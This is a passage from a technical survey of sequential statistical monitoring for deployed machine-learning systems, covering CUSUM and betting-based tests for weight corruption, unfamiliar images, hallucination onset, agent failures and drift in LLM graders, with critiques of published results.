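Where bits flip matters more than how many flip. Flipping most bits barely changes a weight's value, but a flip in the exponent can make it enormous. TERMon clearly separated the 15 harmful corruptions from the 21 harmless ones, which had the same flag rates as a clean model.

However, the 18 models in each format come from only three series of flips, and the models within a series share their earlier flips. The 66.5% flag rate in the running example comes from a series in which accuracy and flag rate were almost the same at 50, 100 and 200 flips, so it probably reflects a single damaging flip. If so, Sateesan and Dushku's average of 88.1% for harmful 32-bit corruptions counts that flip three times. They describe detection as proportional to the damage, and the three levels in the first column fit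 that description. But no model lost between 0.2 and 49.6 points of accuracy, so the flag rate for a fault that lowers accuracy by 5 or 10 points is unknown.

The 8-bit floating-point results are a weaker test. In all five harmful cases, at least one weight had become "not a number", a value that tends to spread through the calculation, and the classifier did no better than chance. A simple search for that value might have found these faults without any learned ranges. In the first 8-bit series, oddly, the damage seen at 100 flips is gone at 200. If the flips accumulated as described, one of the next 100 must have hit the broken weight again, and with about 4.8 million bits to choose from, the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. With 8-bit or 4-bit whole-number weights, even 500 random flips did almost no harm, so there was little to detect.

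The false-alarm times given earlier for TERMon's rules assume independent flags, and tests on separate photographs cannot measure how far flags from successive camera frames depart from independence. Sateesan and Dushku call for an explicit time horizon, a reset policy and a test on clean inferences in their original order. A reset policy specifies what happens after an alarm, for example whether the monitor clears its stored flags once the operator has reloaded the weights. If the monitor keeps them, old flags can contribute to a second alarm on a repaired system.

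How fast the alarm must be depends on what the system controls. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, simulated bits stuck at one in a network that finds cars and other objects in road video. They counted a false object as persistent if it appeared in at least 10 of 15 frames, because they estimated that a vehicle has about half a second to react to one. About 3% of faults in the weights produced persistent false objects. Faults in a weight's most significant exponent bit did so 96% of the time, and the false objects covered more than 81% of the picture on average. By the half-second standard, an alarm should come within 15 frames. On average, the CUSUM meets this limit for the weight corruption, at 6.4 inferences, but not for unfamiliar images.

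### Unfamiliar and adversarial images

Besides using the house-number pictures, Sateesan and Dushku applied 15 kinds of corruption to the test photographs, such as fog, blur and noise. The table gives the flag rate for each corruption at its highest severity. The last column gives the number of inferences an ideally tuned CUSUM needs to accumulate 13.8 nats, ignoring overshoot.

| Change in the input | Flag rate | Inferences needed |
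|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 76.2% | 5 |
| Fog | 15.3% | 49 |
| House numbers | 13.6% | 59 |
| Brightness | 5.7% | 266 |
| Impulse noise | 5.1% | 331 |
| Snow | 4.1% | 523 |
| Each of the ten others | Below 2.3% | More than 2,300 |

A camera delivers 523 images in about 17 seconds, so even a check that misses 96% of snowy pictures could reveal a lasting snowstorm fairly soon. At the lowest rates, the operator would need to know the healthy flag rate more precisely than 8,000 images allow. If a corruption doesn't raise the flag rate, no sequential test can detect it from the flags.

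Sateesan and Dushku compared TERMon with a detector that combines all the measurements into one distance. That detector flagged 4.9% of the house-number pictures. Adding 224 average activations from inside the network raised the share to only 5.4%.

The strict limit on false flags may be a larger part of the problem. It makes sense for a monitor that acts on single flags, but a sequential test can work with many more false flags, provided the flag rate rises enough during a fault. With 1% false flags, for example, the entropy of the output detects only 2.8% of the house-number pictures. Yet it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one clean image and one house-number picture 83.6% of the time. This figure could not exceed 83.2% if the flag rates for clean images and house-number pictures never differed by more than 42 percentage points, so at some threshold the difference must be larger.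 Any two rates that far apart provide at least 0.35 nats per inference, compared with 0.234 for TERMon's full check. With this looser threshold, a CUSUM would need at most about 39 inferences instead of 59.

Sateesan and Dushku conclude from the same figures that designers should judge a measurement at the false-positive rate they intend to use. That is sound advice for single inferences, but information per inference is the better criterion for persistent faults.

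Adversarial images contain small changes, calculated from the classifier's own weights, that make the classifier give a wrong answer. TERMon flagged 1.3% of the successful images from FGSM, a simple one-step attack, and 16.1% of those from PGD, which refines its changes over several steps. Separate ranges for each class helped against PGD, since a single set of ranges for all classes flagged only 4.1%. A successful attack changes the predicted class, and the measurements may then look abnormal for the new class. The attacks were not designed to evade the monitor, so Sateesan and Dushku do not claim that it is robust.

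### Checking the weights directly

An integrity check can also find corrupted weights without any statistics. It calculates a short signature from the stored weights and compares it with that of a clean copy. Sateesan and Dushku describe two such systems from 2021. RADAR calculates checksums over groups of weights and zeroes any group whose checksum doesn't match. HASHTAG does a similar check with hashes on the most vulnerable layers. Healthy weights always pass as long as the stored signatures are intact, so a single failure is enough to raise an alarm.

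An integrity check responds to every change in the weights it covers, whether or not the change affects the model's behaviour. If it covered all the weights, it could have raised an alarm for all 36 corrupted models, including the 21 harmless ones. This is useful when the model can be reloaded with little disruption. On a satellite, stopping to restore the weights may be more disruptive than leaving a harmless bit flip in place. An integrity check also cannot detect a dirty lens or an unfamiliar scene, because neither changes the weights.

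*Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of the network's behaviour that produced no false alarms. The test stores one image and the network's exact output for it, then runs the image again later and compares the results. On three image classifiers, it detected 64% to 84% of single random faults and nearly all groups of five or more. In 9,000 trials with faults, it missed about one that changed the classifier's decision. Running the stored image after every ordinary inference doubles the computing time. On the camera that takes 30 images a second, running it once a second would add about 3%, with an average delay of half a second before a new fault is tested for. Repeating the test with the same image adds no new evidence, because a fault that leaves the output unchanged will do so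 every time.

Their other detector resembles TERMon. It counts the active neurons in each layer and flags an inference if the count is unusual. Its false-flag rate is 0.7% to 4.4%. Köylü and colleagues report that it detects at least 96% of faults that affect the decision, but this figure counts undetected harmless faults as successes. When single faults were tested in one of the networks, AlexNet, the fault changed the top choice in 1.7% of trials and the detector missed this in 0.8% of trials, so it caught only about half of the harmful cases.

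They also suggest running the stored image only after a flag, though they did not test this combination. In the running example, a healthy system would run the stored image about once every 97 inferences, adding about 1% to its computing. Under the weight corruption, the first flag comes after 1.5 inferences on average, and a corruption that halves the model's usefulness would very probably change the stored image's output. The operator would learn of the corruption after two or three inferences, sooner than with the CUSUM and without false alarms. Unfamiliar images would still require a sequential test, because they would not change the stored image's output.

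Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, use a library of stored images, so that one image can reveal a fault that another misses. Their monitor first checks for abnormally large sums of activations. This check identified 98.6% of the wrong predictions caused by faults. If the sums look normal but the network's two highest outputs are close together, the monitor runs the library. With about 21 stored images, the two steps together covered 99.67% of the wrong predictions. The two highest outputs were close for 5.5% of ordinary images, so running all 21 stored images each time would add an average of 1.2 inferences per ordinary image. To detect a persistent fault, an operator could run the library much less often.

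*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that passes activation statistics from every layer to a small trained classifier. After one to eight random bit flips, it detected corrupted models with 91.3% to 97.4% accuracy. Its false-alarm rate was 2.9% to 4.2%, or about one false alarm a second at 30 inferences a second. In the published algorithm, a single positive result marks the model as compromised and can start a repair that resets unusual weights to their layer's average, so a false alarm could damage a healthy model. If the classifier flags about 91% of inferences after a single flip and 4.2% when the weights are intact, and the flags are independent, a CUSUM would need five or six inferences to reach 13.8 nats.

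The 91% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, though. Rahaman and colleagues report an accuracy of 70% to 75% for the 23 least significant of a weight's 32 bits. Their figures average at most about 81% over all 32 bits.

### Conformal martingales for camera images

Instead of giving each image a yes/no flag, a detector for unfamiliar inputs can measure how unusual the image is. Feiyang Cai and Xenofon Koutsoukos did this in 2020 in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, and tested it on simulated emergency braking and self-driving. A network trained on normal camera images reconstructs each new image, and the reconstruction error is the image's score. The *conformal p-value* is the share of normal calibration images with a score at least as high. For a normal image that is independent of the others, the p-value is spread almost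 evenly between 0 and 1.

A gambler can bet that the p-values will be small. One such bet multiplies the money by

$$\epsilon\, p^{\,\epsilon-1}, \qquad 0<\epsilon<1,$$

whose average over evenly spread p-values is exactly 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Averaging over all values of $\epsilon$ avoids having to choose one. The result is a *martingale*, a fair game whose expected value never changes on a healthy system, so Ville's inequality applies.

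Cai and Koutsoukos generated several slightly different reconstructions of each image, combined their p-values into one martingale value, and used a CUSUM to accumulate evidence across images. They reported few false alarms and short delays in the simulations. But the p-values for a single image are far from independent. If ten reconstructions of a normal image all give a p-value of 0.01, then with $\epsilon=0.5$ the martingale value grows by a factor of $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, although one normal image in a hundred has a p-value this low. Ville's inequality therefore does not give the false-alarm rate, and the thresholds need tuning on real data.

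Later work applied betting directly to a model's outputs. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 method by Bar, Shaer and Romano that bets on changes in the entropy of the model's predictions, but object that the entropy may change without the predictions getting any worse. For example, a self-driving car may still recognise every pedestrian in a new town, even though the streets are unfamiliar. If the operator only wants to know when the model makes more mistakes, the monitor should test the error rate itself.

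### Monitoring the error rate with labels

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas designed such a test in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022), for systems that learn the correct answer after each prediction. The operator specifies how much worse the model may become, for example 5 percentage points. As Schirmer and colleagues explain, the test uses two bounds. $U$ is an upper confidence limit on the original error rate, calculated once from labelled data. $L_t$ is a lower limit on the average error rate over the first $t$ predictions in service. With $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance, the alarm sounds when

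$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

The lower limits come from a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that are all correct at the same time with a stated probability. An ordinary confidence limit would fail here for the same reason as a repeated significance test. If the two bounds have error probabilities of $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{source}}$, the lifetime false-alarm probability is at most their sum. This holds however the data change, as long as the observations are independent and the loss from each prediction is bounded. Unlike the Drift Detection Method, the test has a guaranteed limit on false alarms, and it ignores harmless changes.

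The test is slow to detect late changes because it averages over the whole record. In the example used for the Drift Detection Method, the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 predictions. The running average then takes another 3,333 predictions to exceed a tolerance of 5 percentage points, even if the operator knows every rate exactly. If the jump comes after 100,000 predictions, the average takes 33,333 more, compared with about 90 for the CUSUM.

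### Monitoring without labels

Schirmer and colleagues wanted to monitor models that keep changing through *test-time adaptation* and never receive correct answers. This method updates a model in service using only the new inputs, for example by making its predictions more confident. It can extend the model's useful life, but the model can also collapse and assign every input to the same class, often without visible warning.

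Their method flags a prediction when the model's highest class probability is too low. The true error rate is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{flag}) - P(\text{flag, correct}) + P(\text{no flag, wrong}).$$

Without labels, the operator can measure only the first term on the right. Schirmer and colleagues therefore assume that, averaged over the stream, false flags exceed their original rate by no more than the rate of missed errors:

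$$P(\text{flag, correct}) \le P_0(\text{flag, correct}) + P(\text{no flag, wrong}),$$

where $P_0$ refers to the original data. Substituting this gives

$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge P(\text{flag}) - P_0(\text{flag, correct}).$$

For example, if 8% of the original predictions were correct but flagged, and the model now flags 45%, its error rate is at least 37%. The alarm rule is unchanged, except that $L_t$ is now a lower confidence limit on the right-hand side. If the assumption holds, this limit is never higher than the one computed with labels, so the alarm never comes earlier than it would with labels.

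Adaptation also changes the model's overall confidence. After each update, the monitor therefore runs the new model on 1,000 labelled examples from the original data and chooses the confidence threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. A set of 100 examples worked almost as well. The method needs no labels from the new data.

Schirmer and colleagues allowed the error rate to rise by up to 5 points and set the lifetime false-alarm probability at 20%. When photographs had the strongest of five levels of noise from the start, the alarm came after fewer than 25 batches of images for every adaptation method. When the noise increased gradually, the alarm came only slightly later than with labels. The monitor raised no false alarms on clean photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. Because the test allowed a 20% chance of a false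 alarm, the absence of false alarms on a few streams is only weak evidence that they are rare.

In a test for collapse, a model adapted with a learning rate that was far too high soon assigned every image to one class. The monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards, even though it relied on the collapsed model's own confidence. A simpler monitor that treated the model's uncertainty as its error rate missed most violations when the noise increased gradually. It also raised a false alarm on clean photographs with one adaptation method.

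Confidence was a poor signal for methods that adapt only the last layer, because these methods initially give all images nearly the same confidence. The distance between an image's internal representation and the nearest class centre worked better for them. The assumption also failed throughout the noisy stream for a model that did not adapt at all, because the monitor never updated its threshold in that case.

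An operator can't check the assumption without labels from the new data. Suppose a camera gradually dims and the classifier becomes less confident but no less accurate. The flag rate might rise from 20% to 45% while the error rate stays at 12%. The calculation would again put the error rate at 37% or more, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues call for ways to detect such failures without labels. They acknowledge that detection delays may be too long where a late alarm is much more harmful than a false one, and suggest guaranteeing a mean time to false alarm instead of a lifetime probability.

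## Language models and agents: what counts as one observation, and what the tests detect

With an image classifier, each labelled picture is one observation, but there are more choices with a language model. It writes its text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. An *agent*, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a search engine, may take dozens of steps per task. An operator can run a sequential test on the tokens of one answer, the steps of one task, the turns of one conversation or a long series of completed tasks.

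### Choosing the unit

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes monitoring a system through its completed interactions, each made up of a prompt, the model's response and any feedback from a user or tool. The operator reduces each interaction to a score, such as whether the user corrected the answer, and runs a sequential test on the scores. The test is meant to detect a change in the system's behaviour, not to judge whether one answer is good. Such a change can come from a new version of the model, but also from a different mix of users, an updated document collection or a new policy on refusing requests.

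Interactions are rarely independent. A user who gets a poor answer rephrases the question, and the earlier exchange often remains in the model's next input. Xie therefore proposes looking for a change in how each score depends on the past. The article contains no experiments.

The choice of unit determines both what a persistent fault is and where the dependence comes from.

| One observation | A persistent fault | Main source of dependence |
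|---|---|---|
| Token | A false passage | Each token builds on the earlier ones |
| Step of a task | A task that has gone off course | Earlier results stay in the agent's context |
| Turn of a conversation | A mistake that later answers build on | Earlier answers stay in the transcript |
| Completed task or document | A changed model or a new kind of user | Returning users and current topics |
| Fixed answer, graded again | A changed grader | Almost none, if the operator picks the answer at random |

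The same fault can be persistent for one monitor and transient for another. A false passage of 11 tokens gives a token-level monitor 11 chances to detect it, but a monitor that checks each answer once has only one. For an operator who wants to know whether the model itself has changed, an alarm about one answer is only a single flag.

*E-valuator* (2025) treats an agent's whole run as headed for either a correct or an incorrect result, so there is no change to detect. After every step, it tests between the two outcomes using scores from a separate checker. This is Wald's problem rather than Page's, except that the scores depend on one another in complicated ways.

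*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a token-level CUSUM that detects repetition and sudden jumps in the model's uncertainty. It resets at zero and its scores depend on the preceding text, so the paper claims no guarantee from e-process theory and calls for measuring false alarms. The reset alone would remove only the lifetime guarantee, but the dependence is harder to deal with because a long table, for example, may be repetitive for many tokens without anything being wrong.

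Conversations can lack a healthy period. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three language models track budgets, stocks and similar records over 100 turns, with one question per turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never became harder. Şenol had intended those conversations as the healthy baseline, and in most settings no accuracy threshold met the 5% false-alarm target. Checks that don't require knowing the correct answers did not help either. In one model, repeated attempts at the same question became more alike as accuracy fell.

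Şenol also gave the models a correct summary of the current records instead of the transcript, which kept accuracy 52 to 59 percentage points higher. This removed the collapse, so a monitor could test for deliberate changes in difficulty, but one conversation provided too little evidence. In simulations with one conversation, accuracy had to drop by about 50 points for the monitor to detect 80% of changes within 33 turns. Pooling 6 conversations at each turn reduced the required drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10.

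### The start of a hallucinated passage

A *hallucination* is text that a language model presents as fact without support. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures how many tokens pass between the start of the first hallucinated passage and the alarm. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages, so the changes are real. In the test set, 943 of the 2,700 texts contain at least one hallucination. Hallucinated passages average about 11 tokens.

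Each token comes with 33 measurements, including the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. Itkin estimates that they carry 3.5 nats per hallucinated token. The false-alarm rate of 1% is a rate per token, so the mean time to false alarm is 100 tokens. Lorden's limit then gives a delay of

$$\frac{\ln 100}{3.5} \approx 1.3 \text{ tokens}.$$

The table compares the detectors with this floor at the same mean time to false alarm. The recurrent network processes the tokens in order, retains information about earlier ones, and estimates the odds that the current token is hallucinated. The detector in the last row is a CUSUM whose learned score is the logarithm of those odds minus a constant.

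| Detector | Mean delay for the onsets it caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM that assumes normal distributions | About 41 tokens | Not given |
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its output | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

Most of the improvement over the linear detector comes from a better score for each token. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one saves 12.9 tokens, and adding a CUSUM to that score saves another 4.5. The network's memory saves a further 1.9, which is within the noise.

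To explain why even the best detector is nine times slower than the floor, Itkin calculates how much evidence its score delivers. Let $Y$ be the amount that one token adds to the CUSUM, and let $\omega$ be the positive number for which $e^{\omega Y}$ has an expected value of 1 on supported text. This makes $e^{\omega Y}$ a fair bet, and a threshold of $h$ gives a mean time to false alarm of roughly $e^{\omega h}$. During a hallucination the sum rises by an average of $\delta$ per token and takes about $h/\delta$ tokens to reach the threshold, so

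$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{mean time to false alarm})}{\omega\,\delta}.$$

The product $\omega\delta$ is the evidence the score provides per token. It can't exceed the information in the measurements, and equals it only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio, up to scale and an additive constant. For the network, $\omega$ is 0.95 and $\delta$ is 0.82, so the score provides 0.78 of the available 3.5 nats per token, and the predicted delay is 5.9 tokens.

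Recalibrating the network's confidence by multiplying the score by a constant cannot recover the missing evidence, because this raises $\delta$ and lowers $\omega$ by the same factor. A more flexible recalibration raised the evidence by only 12%. Adding measurements of whether five fresh answers contradicted the text did not help either, although these contained new information. According to Itkin, the evidence is lost because the measurements for supported and hallucinated text differ more in their spread than in their averages, and a CUSUM of one score mainly detects a shift in the average.

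The formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, but the observed delay is 11.5, and the difference has no exact explanation. Successive scores have a correlation of 0.94, so each adds less new evidence than an independent score would. The standard correction for dependent data predicts 126 tokens, which is far too long, because the correction applies only when detection takes much longer than the correlation takes to fade.

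The floor is also uncertain. It is calculated from the same normal distributions as the CUSUM that took 41 tokens, and that CUSUM should have come close to the floor if the distributions were accurate. An estimate that doesn't assume normality gives 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Both estimates treat the tokens as independent, and Lorden's formula is only approximate when the mean time to false alarm is this short.

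The share of missed onsets matters more to a user. Itkin counts an onset as missed if the detector raises its alarm before the onset. With a false alarm every 100 tokens on average, arriving at random, this would happen for about 45% of onsets at the 60th token. Counting early alarms as misses probably explains why the learned CUSUM caught more onsets when its threshold was stricter: 19% at a mean time to false alarm of 50 tokens, 24% at 100 and 32% at 200. If each missed onset is counted as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens.

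At this setting, the detector would also raise a false alarm in about 70% of clean texts of average length (roughly 120 tokens). Its alarms often come too late, since only about a third of hallucinated passages last longer than 11.5 tokens.

### Failures during an agent's task

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied CUSUMs to the steps of an agent's task. The data are 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, with agents based on three locally run models and one commercial model. The paper is inconsistent about how many runs used live agents and real tools, giving 770 in one place and all of them in another. Dubey injected most of the failures, for example by corrupting what a tool returned, so that it was known when each one began.

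After every step, the monitor records the content of the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details of the action, such as the tool used and any error. A small network fitted only to healthy runs predicts the next step's values. For each of the three groups of measurements, a CUSUM adds up the standardised prediction error minus an allowance. The alarm sounds when the largest of the three sums passes a threshold that 5% of healthy validation runs exceed. This 5% is a horizon false-alarm probability, with one run as the horizon, estimated from those runs and not guaranteed for others.

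| Injected failure | Share detected, from the worst dataset to the best |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| A change of goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| The wrong document | 0–20% |

Malformed data and wrong documents are hard to detect because the agent may behave normally while working from bad information. Adding measurements of how well each tool result fits the request raised detection from 28% to 59%.

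The monitor needs several steps to accumulate evidence. Compared with a detector that judges each step separately, it caught 9 percentage points more of the injected failures when at most three steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points more when at least nine remained. On AFTraj-2K, a benchmark of agent runs built by other researchers, 61% of failures ended within three steps. The monitor detected only 4.8% of all failures in that benchmark, about the same as the share of healthy runs it was set to flag. It detected 51% of the failures with at least nine steps remaining.

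The threshold also depends on the agent. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating the monitor on the new model restored most of its ability to separate healthy runs from failed ones.

The results look much weaker for failures that nobody injected. In 30 runs without injected faults, with the model set to give more varied output, there were 11 failures. In seven of them the agent stopped without giving an answer, and a simple check for a missing answer caught all seven. In three others the agent invented a count, and the monitor caught one. Even after recalibration on healthy runs with the same setting, the monitor raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A planned follow-up of 55 runs contained only two hallucinations, too few for a conclusion. In purely simulated measurements, the monitor detected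 71% of failures, with false alarms on 4.4% of healthy runs, but Dubey had designed the signs of failure into that simulation and bases no claim about real use on it.

Plain checks worked better than the CUSUMs on tasks with a total that can be recomputed. Dubey's checks recalculate the total from the tool results and confirm that the agent made every required call. They caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, whereas the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms (17%). On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.6%. Rolling a flagged run back and telling the agent which check had failed corrected 45% of the wrong runs, compared with 16% for only rerunning the step.

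These rates also determine how quickly a CUSUM over whole tasks could detect a broken agent. Suppose an agent that had always succeeded starts failing every task after an update. If the monitor's flag rate then rises from 17% to 54%, each task adds an average of 0.35 nats of evidence, and a CUSUM with a mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 tasks would need about 20 failed tasks to detect the fault. The plain checks, even with a healthy flag rate of 4.6%, would need about three failed tasks.

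### Changes across documents, and changes in the grader

A monitor of completed tasks or documents needs a number for each one, and it is hard to choose what to measure before knowing what will change. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the monitor chooses the measure as documents arrive. Before each new document, it searches for a feature that separates recent documents from older ones and bets that the new document will have it. The feature can be the answer to a yes/no question generated by a language model, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

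The bets feed an e-detector, but making them fair requires knowing the feature's average in healthy documents. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from as few as 30 documents, so their guarantee on the mean time to false alarm holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely many documents. For a feature present in half of all documents, an estimate from 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The bets are chosen without using these documents, so they can't be tailored to the error, and in the experiments the mean times to false alarm still met their targets.

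Two of the experiments used artificial shifts in restaurant reviews and bird photographs. The third used clinical notes from the 60 days before and after a real update to the AI system that drafts them at the University of California, San Francisco. The adaptive monitors detected the update faster than monitors with a measure fixed in advance. The questions they had learned showed that doctors restructured the drafts less often and deleted less unnecessary text after the update, so the alarm had largely detected an improvement.

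Many operators instead have a second language model grade each answer. If the grades fall, either the product has become worse or the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these two causes with *anchors*, a fixed set of 200 answers that people have already graded. At every fifth item in the stream, the current grader regrades a randomly chosen anchor. Changes in the product can't affect these grades.

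Let $g$ be the difference between the grader's score and the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $g_0$ be its average at the start. A bet that the grader has become harsher multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1+\lambda\,(g_0-g),$$

where the size of the bet, $\lambda$, depends only on earlier results. A second bet reverses the sign in case the grader has become more lenient. While the grader is unchanged, the random choice of anchor makes the expected multiplier exactly 1, however dependent the product's own answers are. With five rating scales there are ten such e-processes, and an alarm when any of them reaches 100 units keeps the lifetime false-alarm probability within 10%.

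Li tested this on chatbot answers and on summaries, with 60 streams of 1,200 items in each condition and a change to the grader after item 300. Two of the changes were real: a different model version, which graded slightly more leniently, and stricter instructions for the same model. The third was an artificial drop of 0.25 in the scores. In each cell, the first figure is for chatbot answers and the second is for summaries.

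| Test on the anchors | False alarms without a change | New version detected | Stricter instructions detected | Artificial drop detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley test | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The z-test raises many false alarms because it repeats a 5% significance test after every new grade. The e-process raised false alarms in two of 60 streams (3%). It needed a median of about 500 items, or 100 repeat gradings, to detect the new version because the average scores rose by at most 0.07.

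A stricter grader also lowers the product's grades, so it can trigger the separate e-process that tests for a worse product. Li's rule attributes the change to the grader if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or no more than a set number of items after it. With a wait of 300 items, the rule was correct in 110 of 120 streams of answers and all 120 streams of summaries. With a wait of 50, it wrongly blamed the product in 29 streams of answers and 5 of summaries. With only 50 anchors and a repeat grading every 20 items, it made the same error in 48 of the 60 streams of answers where the only change was the artificial drop in the grader.

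The proven limit covers only the opposite mistake. If the product alone changes, the probability of attributing the change to the grader is at most 10%. Li claims the same limit in the conclusion for attributing a grader change to the product, but the proofs don't establish it, and the result depends on which alarm comes first. If both have changed, the rule is designed to attribute the change to the grader, so the operator has to check the product again afterwards.

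Live use also differs from the experiments in two ways. In the experiments, an unchanged grader always gave each anchor its stored score. A live grader's scores may vary from call to call, so its true average can differ slightly from $g_0$, and over a long enough period that difference could cause the e-process to raise a false alarm. The e-process also starts only once in live use, so it would take longer to detect a change after a year than one after 300 items.

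## 1974 to 2026: dependent flags, moving baselines and adaptive attackers

Every false-alarm guarantee, including the one for the anchors, assumes conditions that a real system may not meet. The oldest known difficulty is that successive observations depend on one another.

### Flags that cluster

In 1974, R. A. Johnson and M. Bagshaw published *The Effect of Serial Correlation on the Performance of CUSUM Tests*, a study of measurements that are correlated with earlier ones. They concluded that the ordinary CUSUM is not robust to such correlation.

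Positive correlation between measurements brings false alarms sooner because it increases the variance of the sum. If neighbouring measurements have a correlation of $\phi$, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the variance of a long sum is $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$ times its value for independent measurements, or three times for $\phi = 0.5$. The mean time to false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold divided by this variance, so tripling the variance cuts the exponent to a third. An exponent of 13.8, which corresponds to about a million observations, becomes 4.6, which corresponds to about a hundred. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* gives an approximate formula for a variant of the CUSUM, treating the sum as a correlated random walk between a floor and a threshold.

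Flags can be worked out exactly. Suppose the camera's healthy flag rate is still 1.03%, but a flag is followed by another with probability 0.2, perhaps because a hard scene often lasts for more than one frame. To keep the overall rate at 1.03%, the probability of a flag after an unflagged inference must then be 0.83%. Write $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.0083$ for these two probabilities. The three equations for the two-of-three rule become

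$$M_0 = 1 + bM_1 + (1-b)M_0, \qquad M_1 = 1 + (1-a)M_2, \qquad M_2 = 1 + (1-b)M_0,$$

and their solution is

$$M_0 = \frac{1/b + 2 - a}{1-(1-a)(1-b)} \approx 590.$$

The rule raises a false alarm about every 20 seconds instead of every 161. Stricter rules lose far more.

| Rule | Independent flags | Clustered flags, same overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 4,834 inferences (2.7 minutes) | 590 (20 seconds) |
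| Four of six | 9.2 million (3.6 days) | About 13,000 (7 minutes) |
| CUSUM +4/−1, threshold 14 | 8.2 million (3.2 days) | About 12,000 (7 minutes) |

Each further flag in an unbroken run makes the run about 97 times rarer if flags are independent, but only five times rarer if they are clustered. A rule that waits for a fourth flag to keep false alarms rare therefore loses most of its protection when flags are clustered.

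### Ordered traces, blocks and conditional scores

The most direct remedy is the test Sateesan and Dushku call for, on clean inferences in their original order. The operator runs the monitor on a recorded healthy period and counts the alarms, then repeats the run with the same flags shuffled. The difference between the two counts shows how many alarms come from clustering.

Such a recording has to be long. If a trace contains no false alarm, the operator can be 95% confident that the mean time to false alarm is at least a third of the trace's length, provided false alarms come at nearly random times. Confirming a mean of a million inferences takes three million inferences without a false alarm, or 28 hours of video. The operator can extend a shorter trace by cutting it into blocks and joining randomly drawn blocks into longer sequences. The blocks must be longer than the clusters, and resampling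 cannot add conditions that the recording lacks, such as a snowy night.

An operator who knows how the flags cluster can raise the threshold. In the example, each extra unit of threshold multiplies the CUSUM's mean time to false alarm by about 1.5, compared with about 2.8 for independent flags. Restoring a mean time to false alarm of eight million inferences would take a threshold of about 31 instead of 14, and would raise the mean delay in detecting the weight corruption from 6.4 inferences to about 14.

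A second remedy is to use only every third inference. After a flag, the probability of a flag at the next sampled inference then rises to only 1.7%, so the operator can set $p_0$ to 1.7% and keep the betting guarantee. But this discards two-thirds of the evidence. If hard scenes last ten seconds, the sampled inferences would have to be at least ten seconds apart.

Letting the score depend on the previous inference makes better use of the data. In the example, a flag after an unflagged inference is strong evidence of the weight corruption and adds $\ln(0.665/0.0083) = 4.38$ nats. A flag directly after another flag adds only $\ln(0.665/0.2) = 1.20$ nats, because healthy flags often come in pairs. Each score is still a fair bet given the past, so the general guarantee for the mean time to false alarm holds. Mousavi and Reynolds built their CUSUM for this kind of dependence. For measurements,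 quality engineers similarly predict each value from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* compares traditional charts with two that Alwan and Roberts designed for correlated data in 1988.

The next table gives the approximate number of inferences needed to gather 13.8 nats, assuming that flags are independent during the fault.

| Method | Weight corruption | Unfamiliar images |
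|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores (guarantee no longer holds) | 6 | 59 |
| Scores that depend on the previous inference | 12 | 61 |
| Every third inference | 20 | 245 |
| One limit of 20% on the healthy flag probability | 27 | No gain on average |

Clustering makes the weight corruption much harder to detect, because the evidence for it consists largely of adjacent flags. It has almost no effect on detecting unfamiliar images, whose flags are usually several inferences apart. These scores are only as good as the model of the clustering. If the chance of a flag depends on the last hundred frames and not just the last one, the operator has to model that too. The operator still has to test the finished monitor on an ordered trace.

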